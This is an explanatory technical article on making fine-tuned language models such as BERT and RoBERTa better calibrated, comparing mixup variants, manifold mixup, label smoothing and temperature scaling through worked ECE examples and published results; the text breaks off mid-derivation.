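# Mixup and manifold regularization for calibrated fine-tuning of language models

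## How calibration is measured and what mixup and temperature scaling do

Mixup and manifold regularization are two ways of training a neural network on synthetic examples alongside real ones. Mixup takes a weighted average of two training examples and uses the same weights to average their labels. Manifold regularization shifts the network's vector representation of a single example a short distance in a chosen direction. Researchers have tried both methods to reduce overconfidence in fine-tuned language models, whose predicted probability of being right is often higher than their accuracy. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match its accuracy.

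Most of the direct experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are small by present standards, as text classifiers. Temperature scaling is an alternative to both mixup and manifold regularization. It corrects the model's confidence with a single number, which takes a fraction of a second to fit after training.

### Fine-tuning, logits and confidence

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the two-stage training procedure that these classifiers follow. In pre-training, the network reads about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia and learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text on both sides. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled examples of one task, such as sentence pairs marked "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

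Fine-tuning changes the network's structure only slightly. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every input, and the last layer's vector at that position represents the whole text. In the smaller BERT, this vector has 768 entries. Fine-tuning adds a matrix with a row of 768 weights for each class, so a three-class task adds 2,304 weights to a network of about 110 million, and training adjusts the old and new weights together. RoBERTa keeps this design but was pre-trained for longer on a larger corpus.

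Multiplying the sentence vector by the new matrix gives one number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These numbers are the *logits*. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the model's *confidence*.

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, linked overconfidence to this loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. In one of their image classifiers, test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the predicted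 probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the test data.

### Expected calibration error

Perfect calibration means that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 are right, and likewise at every other level. No finite test set holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this, so the usual measure groups neighbouring values. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins, usually of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps according to how many of the $n$ predictions each bin holds:

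$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a three-class model makes ten predictions, and take two bins.

| Bin | Confidences | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| above 0.5 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 4 of 6 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

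The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.16, or 16%.

Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 4% and 10% for most of the image and text networks they tested. Early reports on BERT disagree. Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained BERT and an older convolutional network on fifteen categories of newsgroup posts. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5% against 4.0%. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured BERT and RoBERTa on inference, paraphrase and commonsense tasks and found ECEs between 1.8% and 2.7%. Kong and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to fine-tuning very large networks on little labelled data. That could explain why the two papers disagree, since the newsgroup collection is small and the inference and paraphrase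 sets are large, but the papers differ in too many other ways to be sure.

ECE depends on the bins. Merging the two bins in the table gives an average confidence of 0.72, an accuracy of 0.60 and an ECE of 12%, because underconfidence in the low bin now offsets some of the overconfidence in the high one. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves the general result: with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error. Narrower bins reduce this offsetting but leave few examples in each, and the accuracy of a bin with three examples is mostly luck. Because ECE takes absolute values, it counts this random variation as miscalibration. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) simulated models of known calibration and found that this bias from small test sets is worst for the best-calibrated models. A drop in ECE from 1.5%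 to 1.0% on a small test set is therefore weak evidence of better calibration, while a drop from 9% to 4% is much stronger evidence.

The choice of bins affects ECE more in some studies than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) had GPT-5.2 report its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 for a multiple-choice benchmark. The reports clustered at a few values such as 95 and 100, and the ECE varied by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20 to 50 bins for methods that label every pixel of an image, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. ECE values are safer to compare within one paper, on one set of bins, than across papers. For example, Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while Desai and Durrett used 10.

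*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, because an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE.

A more serious weakness of ECE is that a useless model can score perfectly. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats. A model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the base rate scored better than honest prediction on every earlier calibration measure. ECE can also disagree with measures that reward informative probabilities. In the text and image classification experiments in *JUCAL* (2026), a method that calibrates several models and then pools them came second on the other metrics and near the bottom on ECE.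 ECE is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it, and many papers add the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) or the cross-entropy.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. With logits (3, 1, 0), the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at $T = 1$, which changes nothing. At $T = 2$ the logits become (1.5, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Confidence drops by more than 20 percentage points, but the first class is still the most probable. As $T$ grows, the probabilities of all $K$ classes approach $1/K$, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

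Dividing the logits by a positive number $T$ keeps them in order, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also showed that a higher temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output, a standard measure of its spread. Chatbot users may know temperature as a setting they adjust by hand to vary the generated text. Calibration uses the same arithmetic but fits $T$ to data.

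To fit the temperature $T$, one keeps some labelled examples out of training, computes their logits once, and picks the $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy on them. Fitting a single parameter carries little risk of overfitting. Mattei and Loureiro describe an exception, which occurs when the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero, so minimising it makes the model even more confident. Requiring $T \geq 1$ prevents this.

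Temperature scaling works well for such a simple method. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for an image classifier, from 6.6% to 1.8% for a sentiment classifier, and from 8.0% to 4.1% for a newsgroup classifier. ECE on a Reuters news dataset was already 0.85% and rose slightly. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa to about 1% or below on test data from the same source as the training data.

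Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, and that temperature suits only the kind of data it was fitted on. In Desai and Durrett's tests, the best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG, a commonsense task in which the model picks one of four sentence endings, and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, a harder dataset of the same kind. Scaling with the temperature learned on SWAG barely changed BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG, which was 12.6% before scaling and 12.8% after.

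### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of the probability in each training target from the correct class to the wrong classes, divided equally among them. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Training then no longer pushes the network's confidence to 1, because the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the smoothed target.

Desai and Durrett found that label smoothing worked badly on data like the training data and often well on other data. It raised BERT's ECE from 2.5% to 7.1% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for inference, but cut RoBERTa's from 11.9% to 2.1% on HellaSWAG. Another limitation is that label smoothing gives every wrong class the same share of the label, regardless of the example.

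### Mixup

Mixup softens labels too, but ties each soft label to a matching change in the input. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it for images, speech and tables of data. From two random training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, with each label written as a vector that has a 1 for the correct class, it builds

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j.$$

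Let $x_i = (0.2, 0.8)$ with label (1, 0, 0), $x_j = (1.0, 0.4)$ with label (0, 1, 0), and $\lambda = 0.7$. The mixed input is (0.14 + 0.30, 0.56 + 0.12) = (0.44, 0.68), and its label is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The network trains on this pair as if it were a real example, so it learns to shift its prediction gradually from one class to the other along the line between the two inputs.

The weight $\lambda$ is a fresh random draw from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and is symmetric about one half. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in label smoothing.) At $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. Below 1, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so the mixture is close to one of the two original examples, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup becomes ordinary training. Large values of $\alpha$ concentrate the weights around one half. The best $\alpha$ varies by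 task, so a setting can't simply be carried over to a new one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training images, Zhang and colleagues got gains with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit. They used 1 on smaller image sets, and chose 32 when half the training labels were deliberately wrong.

Mixup adds little computation because an implementation can mix a batch of examples with a shuffled copy of itself. In preliminary trials, mixing three or more examples did not improve results further, and mixing only examples of the same class removed the benefit. The aim at this stage was to improve accuracy, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, mixup lowered one network's error from 25.6% to 21.1%.

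Images can be averaged directly because they are grids of numbers. Text is made of words, so methods for text mix the vectors inside the network or combine sentences in another way. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for mixing internal vectors as $\hat{z} = \lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j)$, where $f$ is the part of the network before the point of mixing.

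### The data manifold

Whether a mixed example is sensible to train on depends on where it lies in the space of possible vectors. Researchers usually assume that real examples fill only a small, possibly curved region of this space, called the *data manifold*. This is plausible for text, since 768 numbers picked at random will almost surely match no sentence that anyone has written. But nobody knows the region's exact shape, so methods that rely on it have to guess it from the training data.

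Kong and colleagues object that mixup combines examples along a straight line, which can leave the curved region where real data lie. If the data lay on a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be (0.5, 0.5), only 0.71 from the centre. They propose smaller, directed steps instead. Their *on-manifold samples* are synthetic examples that should stay close to real data, while their *off-manifold samples* should lie outside it, and the model should be unsure about them. Even the on-manifold samples are approximate, because the network used to choose the direction learned from limited data, so Kong and colleagues keep the steps small.

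Mixing can also fail in the opposite way, when the average of two examples falls on or near a real example of another class and so gets the wrong label. Jin and colleagues call this *manifold intrusion* and discuss methods that adapt the mixing weight to avoid it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is easier on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. Papers often also report results on "out-of-distribution" data, a term that covers situations requiring different behaviour.

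Under *domain shift*, the task and labels stay the same but the source of the data changes. Accuracy usually falls, and confidence should fall by the same amount. Desai and Durrett trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, which has the same three labels but a wider range of genres. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 73.5%, and its ECE rose from 2.5% to 7.0%. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) uses "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-domain" interchangeably for this case.

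A *foreign input*, which Kong and colleagues call "out-of-distribution", belongs to none of the model's classes. An example is a film review sent to a classifier of newsgroup posts. Since every possible answer is wrong, the model should ideally assign probability $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes. A threshold on confidence can then catch the input.

Spreading confidence evenly across the possible answers is right for foreign inputs but can be badly wrong under domain shift. If BERT kept its choices on MNLI but gave each a confidence of one third, it would be right 73.5% of the time and its ECE would be 40%. On HellaSWAG, the same change would appear to improve calibration. BERT gets only 34.5% of those four-way questions right, so a constant confidence of 25% would give an ECE of 9.5%, below the 12.6% that Desai and Durrett measured. A low ECE on a very hard test set may therefore reflect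 little more than a general lowering of confidence.

*Perturbed inputs* are familiar examples altered by typos, swapped words, paraphrasing or adversarial edits, which an attacker chooses to make the model fail. The correct label stays the same, so confidence should follow accuracy, as it should under domain shift. If typos cut a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%, its average confidence should also fall to 70%. An edit that doesn't reduce accuracy is no reason for lower confidence.

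## Why two sentences are harder to average than two images

The average of two photographs is another photograph. It may look like a double exposure, but every pixel still has a valid brightness. A language model, by contrast, looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors, its *token embeddings*. In GPT-2, this table has 50,257 rows. Averaging row numbers is useless, because rows 300 and 4,000 average to row 2,150, whose token has nothing to do with the other two. Averaging the vectors in two rows gives a vector the model can process, but it almost never matches the vector of any actual token.

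Sentences also differ in length, and the words that decide the label can be anywhere in them.

### A worked example

Suppose we mix a negative review, "The plot was dull", with a positive one, "I loved every minute of this film", giving the negative review a weight of 0.6 and counting each word as one token. The simplest way is to pad the shorter review with zeros to seven positions and then take the weighted average at each position.

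| Position | Negative review | Positive review | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | I | 0.6 × the + 0.4 × I |
| 2 | plot | loved | 0.6 × plot + 0.4 × loved |
| 3 | was | every | 0.6 × was + 0.4 × every |
| 4 | dull | minute | 0.6 × dull + 0.4 × minute |
| 5 | (zeros) | of | 0.4 × of |
| 6 | (zeros) | this | 0.4 × this |
| 7 | (zeros) | film | 0.4 × film |

"Dull" and "loved" carry the two opinions, but "dull" is mixed with "minute" and "loved" with "plot". The last three positions hold ordinary word embeddings scaled to 40% of their usual size. The pairing also depends arbitrarily on word order. If the negative review began with "Honestly", its meaning would hardly change, but "dull" would be mixed with "of", and every other pair in the table would change too.

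The mixed label is 0.6 negative and 0.4 positive, and it depends only on the mixing weight. The word "not" would get the same 0.6 weight as "the", although it can reverse a review's meaning. It's hard to tell whether 0.6 negative is the right label, because nobody can read the seven vectors in the table. Someone looking at a blended image of a cat and a dog can at least see that the dog is fainter.

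### Averaging word vectors and sentence vectors

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019) introduced the zero-padding method as wordMixup in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*. It is a form of *input mixup*, which mixes token embeddings before the network processes them. They compared it with senMixup, which runs each sentence through the network separately and averages the two resulting sentence vectors. Both methods average the labels with the same weight they use for the vectors.

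Sentence vectors all have the same size, so senMixup needs no padding and doesn't have to match up positions. However, little of the network is left to process the mixture. If the last step is a single matrix $W$, as in the standard BERT classifier, the logits of the mixture are just the average of the two original sets of logits:

$$W\bigl(\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j\bigr) = \lambda z_i + (1-\lambda)z_j$$

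Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the sentence vectors. Training can still change the earlier layers that produce them, but no layer has to process a blended sentence.

Guo, Mao and Zhang tested both methods on five small datasets, using two kinds of network that predate BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word. On sorting questions into six types, wordMixup raised the LSTM's accuracy from 86.5% to 90.5%, and senMixup raised it to 89.4%. On film reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 78.0% with wordMixup and to 77.9% with senMixup. So wordMixup's cruder position-by-position averaging worked about as well as senMixup.

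WordMixup did worse when the word vectors were fixed during training. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, it lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 77.5% with fixed random vectors, and from 85.7% to 84.5% with fixed pre-trained ones. Mixup may work better when the network can adjust its word vectors to suit the mixtures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because wordMixup still raised accuracy on the question task from 92.0% to 94.2% with fixed pre-trained vectors. The paper doesn't explain what the mixed sentences look like or why mixing them helps.

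Later variants change the mixing weights. Jin and colleagues describe Nonlinear Mixup, which uses a separate weight for every dimension of every word and learns how to mix the labels from the input. This addresses the objection that a single weight can't describe how much each sentence contributes to the meaning. But the label then depends on another learned component, which can be wrong.

### Mixing in the middle of BERT

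*MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) proposed TMix, which mixes two texts partway through the network. TMix runs the texts separately through the first $m$ layers of BERT, takes a weighted average of their vectors at each position, and passes the result through the remaining layers. It averages the labels with the same weights, and always gives the larger weight to the first text. TMix picks $m$ at random from 7, 9 and 12 in a 12-layer network. Chen and colleagues chose these layers because earlier research had found that they hold information about both syntax and meaning.

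By layer 7, the vector for "dull" also contains information about the words around it, so mixing it with the vector for "minute" should matter less. But TMix still pairs vectors by position and needs padding.

The choice of layer clearly affected accuracy in a test on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. With ten labelled articles per topic, BERT reached 69.5% accuracy without mixup. Mixing at the embeddings or the first two layers gave 69.3%, mixing at layers 3 and 4 gave 70.4%, and mixing at layers 7, 9 and 12 gave 74.1%. Adding layer 6 to the last set lowered accuracy to 72.2%, so chance may partly explain which set did best. With 2,500 labelled articles per topic, TMix added only 0.2 points to BERT's 90.8%.

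The full MixText method also uses unlabelled texts. It labels each one by averaging the model's own predictions for the text and two paraphrases of it, then sharpening the result. These labels may already be wrong when the method averages them to make mixed labels. With ten labelled articles per topic, the full method raised accuracy on AG News to 88.4%.

### Mixing BERT's final output

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2020) averaged BERT's final output vectors in *Mixup-Transformer*, much as senMixup does for older networks. They fixed the mixing weight at 0.5 after finding that values from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference on one task. Two texts from different classes therefore always get a half-and-half label, and training never includes a label such as 0.9 and 0.1. They also trained without mixup for the first half of the run, so that the vectors would be useful before mixing began.

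Mixup improved 14 of 16 results across two sizes of BERT and eight language tasks, by about one point on average. The largest gain was on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 71.8%. RTE's development set has only 277 examples, so that gain is ten more correct answers. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the paper gives two different accuracies for the larger BERT without mixup, 86.3% and 85.5%, a difference as large as many of the reported gains.

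### Swapping words instead of averaging them

*SSMix* (Yoon, Kim and Park, 2021) replaces a few neighbouring tokens in one text with the same number of tokens from another, instead of blending vectors. It swaps the least salient tokens of the first text for the most salient tokens of the second, where *saliency* measures how strongly the training loss reacts to a small change in a token's vector. The second text's share of the label is the share of tokens in the mixed text that came from it.

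SSMix worked best when it replaced about 10% of the text, with a minimum of one token, so it would swap a single token in the worked example. If "was" is the least salient word in the negative review and "loved" is the most salient in the positive one, the result is "The plot loved dull". One of its four words came from the positive review, so the label is 0.75 negative and 0.25 positive.

Every token in the text SSMix produces is real, and people can read it. SSMix leaves BERT's special tokens unchanged, including the separator between the two sentences of a pair. Averaging by position can blend a separator with an ordinary word if the first sentences of two pairs differ in length. But training with SSMix takes about twice as long as with the other mixup methods, and the new text is often nonsense.

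The label remains doubtful because SSMix identifies the words that matter most but then counts all words equally when setting the label. The problem is worse for sentence pairs. The paper's example combines the pair "Fun for only children." and "Fun for adults and children." with a pair about data synthesis to produce "Problems for only children." and "Fun for issues and children." The new label comes mostly from the first pair, but whether one of the new sentences follows from the other has little to do with either original pair.

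Yoon and colleagues compared the methods on BERT. They included a control that replaces random tokens with a placeholder for unknown words and keeps the original label, so it adds noise without mixing anything. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI (inference) | RTE (inference) | TREC (47 question types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
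| No mixup | 92.96 | 84.27 | 65.56 | 86.68 |
| Input mixup | 93.03 | 84.35 | 67.73 | 90.04 |
| TMix | 93.03 | 84.33 | 66.86 | 90.16 |
| Random placeholders | 93.10 | 84.46 | 66.86 | 89.24 |
| SSMix | 93.10 | 84.54 | 67.22 | 90.24 |

The three mixup methods have similar accuracy. In sorting questions into 47 types, SSMix gained 3.56 points over ordinary training, but random placeholders alone gained 2.56. The one-point difference is five of the 500 test questions. Most of the benefit may therefore come from training on damaged text, which needs no mixed labels.

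The comparison also favours every mixup method over ordinary training. Yoon and colleagues first trained without mixup, then continued with mixup from the best checkpoint, and reported the higher score of the two stages, so a harmful method could hardly have scored below ordinary training. For SST-2, MNLI and RTE, they also chose the best checkpoint using the same data as for the reported scores.

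These papers on text measured accuracy or similar task scores, and did not test whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

### Manifold mixup

The idea of mixing inside a network came from image research. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, gave a general procedure, of which TMix is a version for BERT. For each batch of training examples, it works as follows:

1. Pick a layer at random from a chosen set, which may include the input.
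2. Run two batches of examples through the network up to that layer.
3. Average their vectors and their labels with the same random weight.
4. Run the averaged vectors through the rest of the network.
5. Compute the loss and update all the layers, including those before the mixing point.

Mixing different pairs of examples can give the same point conflicting labels. Suppose the midpoint between a red example and a blue one is labeled 50% red and 50% blue. The line between another red example and another blue one may pass through the same point, where the label is 5% red and 95% blue. If the examples' vectors are fixed, the network can't match both labels. Updating the earlier layers lets the network move these vectors and arrange the classes so that mixes at the same point always have the same label.

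Verma and colleagues proved that a perfect arrangement exists if the vectors have enough dimensions and the network can place the examples anywhere. Each class then lies in a flat region with $D - K + 1$ dimensions, where $D$ is the size of the vectors and $K$ is the number of classes. For BERT's 768-entry vectors and three classes, that is 766 dimensions, so the theorem requires very little flattening. In practice, the flattening was larger. On handwritten digits, manifold mixup cut the variation of each class's vectors outside their main direction from 78.7 to 41.0, while mixup on the input images cut it to 66.9.

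Another experiment supports the importance of the earlier layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, manifold mixup reduced one network's error from 4.83% to 2.95%. When the researchers stopped the training signal from passing back through the mixing point, the error fell only to 4.33%.

The best depth for mixing differed between this image work and the AG News test. On CIFAR-10, mixing only the input images raised accuracy from 95.3% to 96.7%, while mixing only at one later layer gave 95.2%, no better than ordinary training. On AG News, mixing at early layers didn't improve accuracy, while mixing at later layers raised it by almost five points. We would expect this difference if blended images make sense and blended word vectors don't. But the evidence for mixing text at later layers is suggestive at best, because the AG News test used only 40 labelled articles and input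 mixup did about as well as TMix in the larger comparison by Yoon and colleagues.

Despite its name, manifold mixup doesn't check whether a mixture lies on the data manifold. It relies on the network to learn vectors for which straight lines make sense. (Kong and colleagues' on-manifold samples also combine two examples and their labels, but each sample stays within a short distance of the first example and moves only slightly towards the second.)

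### Manifold intrusion

*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) introduced the term *manifold intrusion* for mixtures that closely resemble real examples of another class. When they blended a handwritten "1" with a "5", the result looked like an "8". Mixup labelled it half "1" and half "5", although the training data contained similar images labelled "8".

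They proved that no classifier can satisfy both labels. Assume that every real example belongs to exactly one class, and let $G$ be a perfect classifier that gives each real example's class a probability of 1. Mixup also requires

$$G\bigl(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j\bigr) = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If the two labels differ and $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side splits the probability between two classes. But if the mixed input is also a real example, the left-hand side must put all the probability on one class. The network can't satisfy both, so it has to fit one of the labels badly. The paper argues that this is a large part of why mixup reduces accuracy when the distribution of mixing weights is badly chosen.

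The same thing could happen with sentence vectors. Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and places "The film was dreadful" at −1, "The film was average" at 0 and "The film was brilliant" at 1. An equal mixture of the first and last reviews lands at 0, on the neutral review, but its label is half negative and half positive, with no weight on neutral. If the task had only the negative and positive classes, that label would be reasonable. So whether a mixture intrudes depends on the set of classes as well as on the texts.

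Swapping words between two reviews can reproduce one of them exactly but give it the wrong label. If "Well" from the positive review "Well worth seeing" replaces "Not" in the negative review "Not worth seeing", the result is identical to the positive review. Its label is 67% negative, because two of its three words came from the negative review. SSMix should make this rarer than random swapping does, because it uses saliency to choose which words to replace, and "not" is probably too important to be replaced. Input mixup is also less likely to reproduce a review exactly, because a blend of two token embeddings rarely matches a real token.

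Guo, Mao and Zhang's solution, AdaMixUp, learns which mixing weights are safe. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes its two extra networks, one that sets the range of weights and one that predicts whether a mixture would intrude. AdaMixUp may not transfer easily to text because it mixes inputs and, according to Verma and colleagues, its developers reported much worse results when they applied it to hidden layers. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that mixed examples can also contradict each other, even if neither lands on a real example. Choosing the pairs instead of drawing them at random can also influence where the mixtures land.

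### Do points between embeddings mean anything?

Mixup on text would be easier to justify if real tokens lay on a smooth surface, or if language models treated the points between them as meaningful. Two papers from 2025 reach very different conclusions about token embedding space, but they study different things.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface. The test counts how many other tokens lie within a given distance of one token. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by four on a flat sheet and by eight in a solid block. In general, the count grows as $r^d$, where $r$ is the distance and $d$ is the number of dimensions. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $d$, so a sudden change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface around that token.

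All four language models tested had such irregularities: at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia-6.9B, 40 in Mistral-7B and 33 in Llemma-7B. That is only about one token in a thousand, but passing the test is not evidence that the surface is smooth around the other tokens. The estimated number of dimensions also varied greatly between tokens, whereas a manifold has the same number everywhere. In GPT-2, the estimate was 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

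These results weaken the idea that input mixup creates *on-manifold samples*, since there may be no single smooth surface for the mixtures to lie on, but they don't show that mixing fails. The test can't distinguish a true break in the surface from a very sharp curve. It also covers only the embeddings of single tokens, so it doesn't directly apply to the sentence vectors that senMixup and Mixup-Transformer average. Robinson and colleagues expect models to give less stable answers to prompts with irregular tokens, but they leave testing this to future work.

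In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) studied how trained models respond to inputs that no real text could produce. In one experiment, they gave Llama 3 a sentence that repeats "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. They then reduced the weight of those four words in the model's attention, the step that combines information from different positions. As the weight fell, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. The model seemed to treat four half-weight apples as fewer than four apples, rather than failing on the unfamiliar input. They found similar effects across 200 counting tasks.

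Averaging two tokens is different from reducing one token's weight. Marro and colleagues report that language models give the points between two embeddings a meaning distinct from that of either token. This supports the view that blended inputs aren't just noise to the model, but it is a problem for mixup. If the point between "dull" and "loved" has a third meaning, there is no reason its label should be a weighted average of negative and positive.

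Both papers can be right, because real tokens may be scattered irregularly while the network still responds smoothly between them. Both tested Mistral-7B, so the two findings may well hold for the same model. But both studied already-trained models, whereas mixup changes the model by training it to respond to mixtures. Neither paper tests whether the mixed label is right for the mixture.

A blended example may not need to make sense if the aim is better probabilities. Verma and colleagues ran a small experiment with computer-generated images of digits at different angles. Blending the pixels of two images produced pictures that made no sense, but training on them still improved the probabilities the network gave to the correct answers, with little gain in accuracy. Blending the angles, which produced sensible pictures, helped much more.

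The improvement isn't guaranteed, however. On photographs of house numbers, mixing the input images reduced one network's error from 2.89% to 2.76% but made its predicted probabilities worse, raising test cross-entropy from 0.136 to 0.212. Manifold mixup improved both, reducing error to 2.27% and cross-entropy to 0.122.

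## How mixed labels change a model's confidence

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test of how mixup affects calibration. They trained image classifiers on four small datasets and on ImageNet, and compared mixup with ordinary training, label smoothing and a loss that directly penalises confident predictions. Mixup generally had the lowest ECE on the small datasets. The table gives their results for one network, ResNet-18, in percent.

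| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, share 0.1 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

The two mixup settings have almost the same accuracy, but ECE is far higher at α = 1 because the network becomes underconfident. Across the experiments, ECE was lowest with α between 0.2 and 0.4. Even with a well-chosen α, mixup improves on ordinary training by only 0.4 and 1.4 points in this table. On ImageNet, mixup calibrated the larger of two networks better than label smoothing did, but not the smaller one.

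For text, they used input mixup on a convolutional network that predates BERT. Mixup improved calibration on all three datasets, which contained short film reviews, long film reviews and questions. They left out newer language models because they wanted to study calibration, not to set accuracy records.

Manifold mixup, which mixes hidden states, calibrated ResNet-18 less well than mixup on the input images. On CIFAR-100, the model's ECE after 200 passes over the data was 22% with manifold mixup and 4.7% with input mixup. With manifold mixup, it fell to 6% after 2,000 passes. This slow improvement may be a concern for language models, because fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes.

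Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the mixed images or the mixed labels by blending images as usual but giving each blend the full label of the image with the larger weight. The improvement in calibration disappeared, so they concluded that soft labels are essential. But Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, later found that mixing only the inputs cut ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.7% to 1.9%, about as low as full mixup at its best setting. On CIFAR-100, it cut ECE from 13.0% to 8.1% at best, while full mixup reached 3.1%. Mixing only the inputs can therefore improve calibration, but mixing the labels too can improve it much more.

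Mixup also lowered confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photographs and tested it on photographs of other classes and on random noise. They measured how often the network gave higher confidence to an image from a familiar class than to an unfamiliar one. Mixup raised this figure from 81% to 83% for photographs and from 73% to 96% for noise. Temperature scaling reduced it to 56% for photographs and 54% for noise, barely better than chance. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the drop to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but that can't be the full explanation, because the measure depends only on how the images rank against each other.

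### The average mixed label

We can calculate how much probability mixup takes away from the main class in a label. When two examples have different classes, the larger share of the label is $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$. The Beta distribution is symmetric, so the average of this share is twice the integral over its upper half:

$$m = 2\int_{1/2}^{1} \lambda\,\frac{\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}}{B(\alpha,\alpha)}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\alpha\,4^{\alpha}\,B(\alpha,\alpha)}$$

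$B(\alpha,\alpha)$ is the constant that makes the distribution's total probability one. At α = 1, $B$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.75. At α = 0.4, $B$ is 4.23, so $m$ = 0.5 + 1/(0.4 × 1.74 × 4.23) = 0.84.

Some pairs share a class, and their label stays whole. With $K$ equally common classes, this happens for one pair in $K$, so the average top share is

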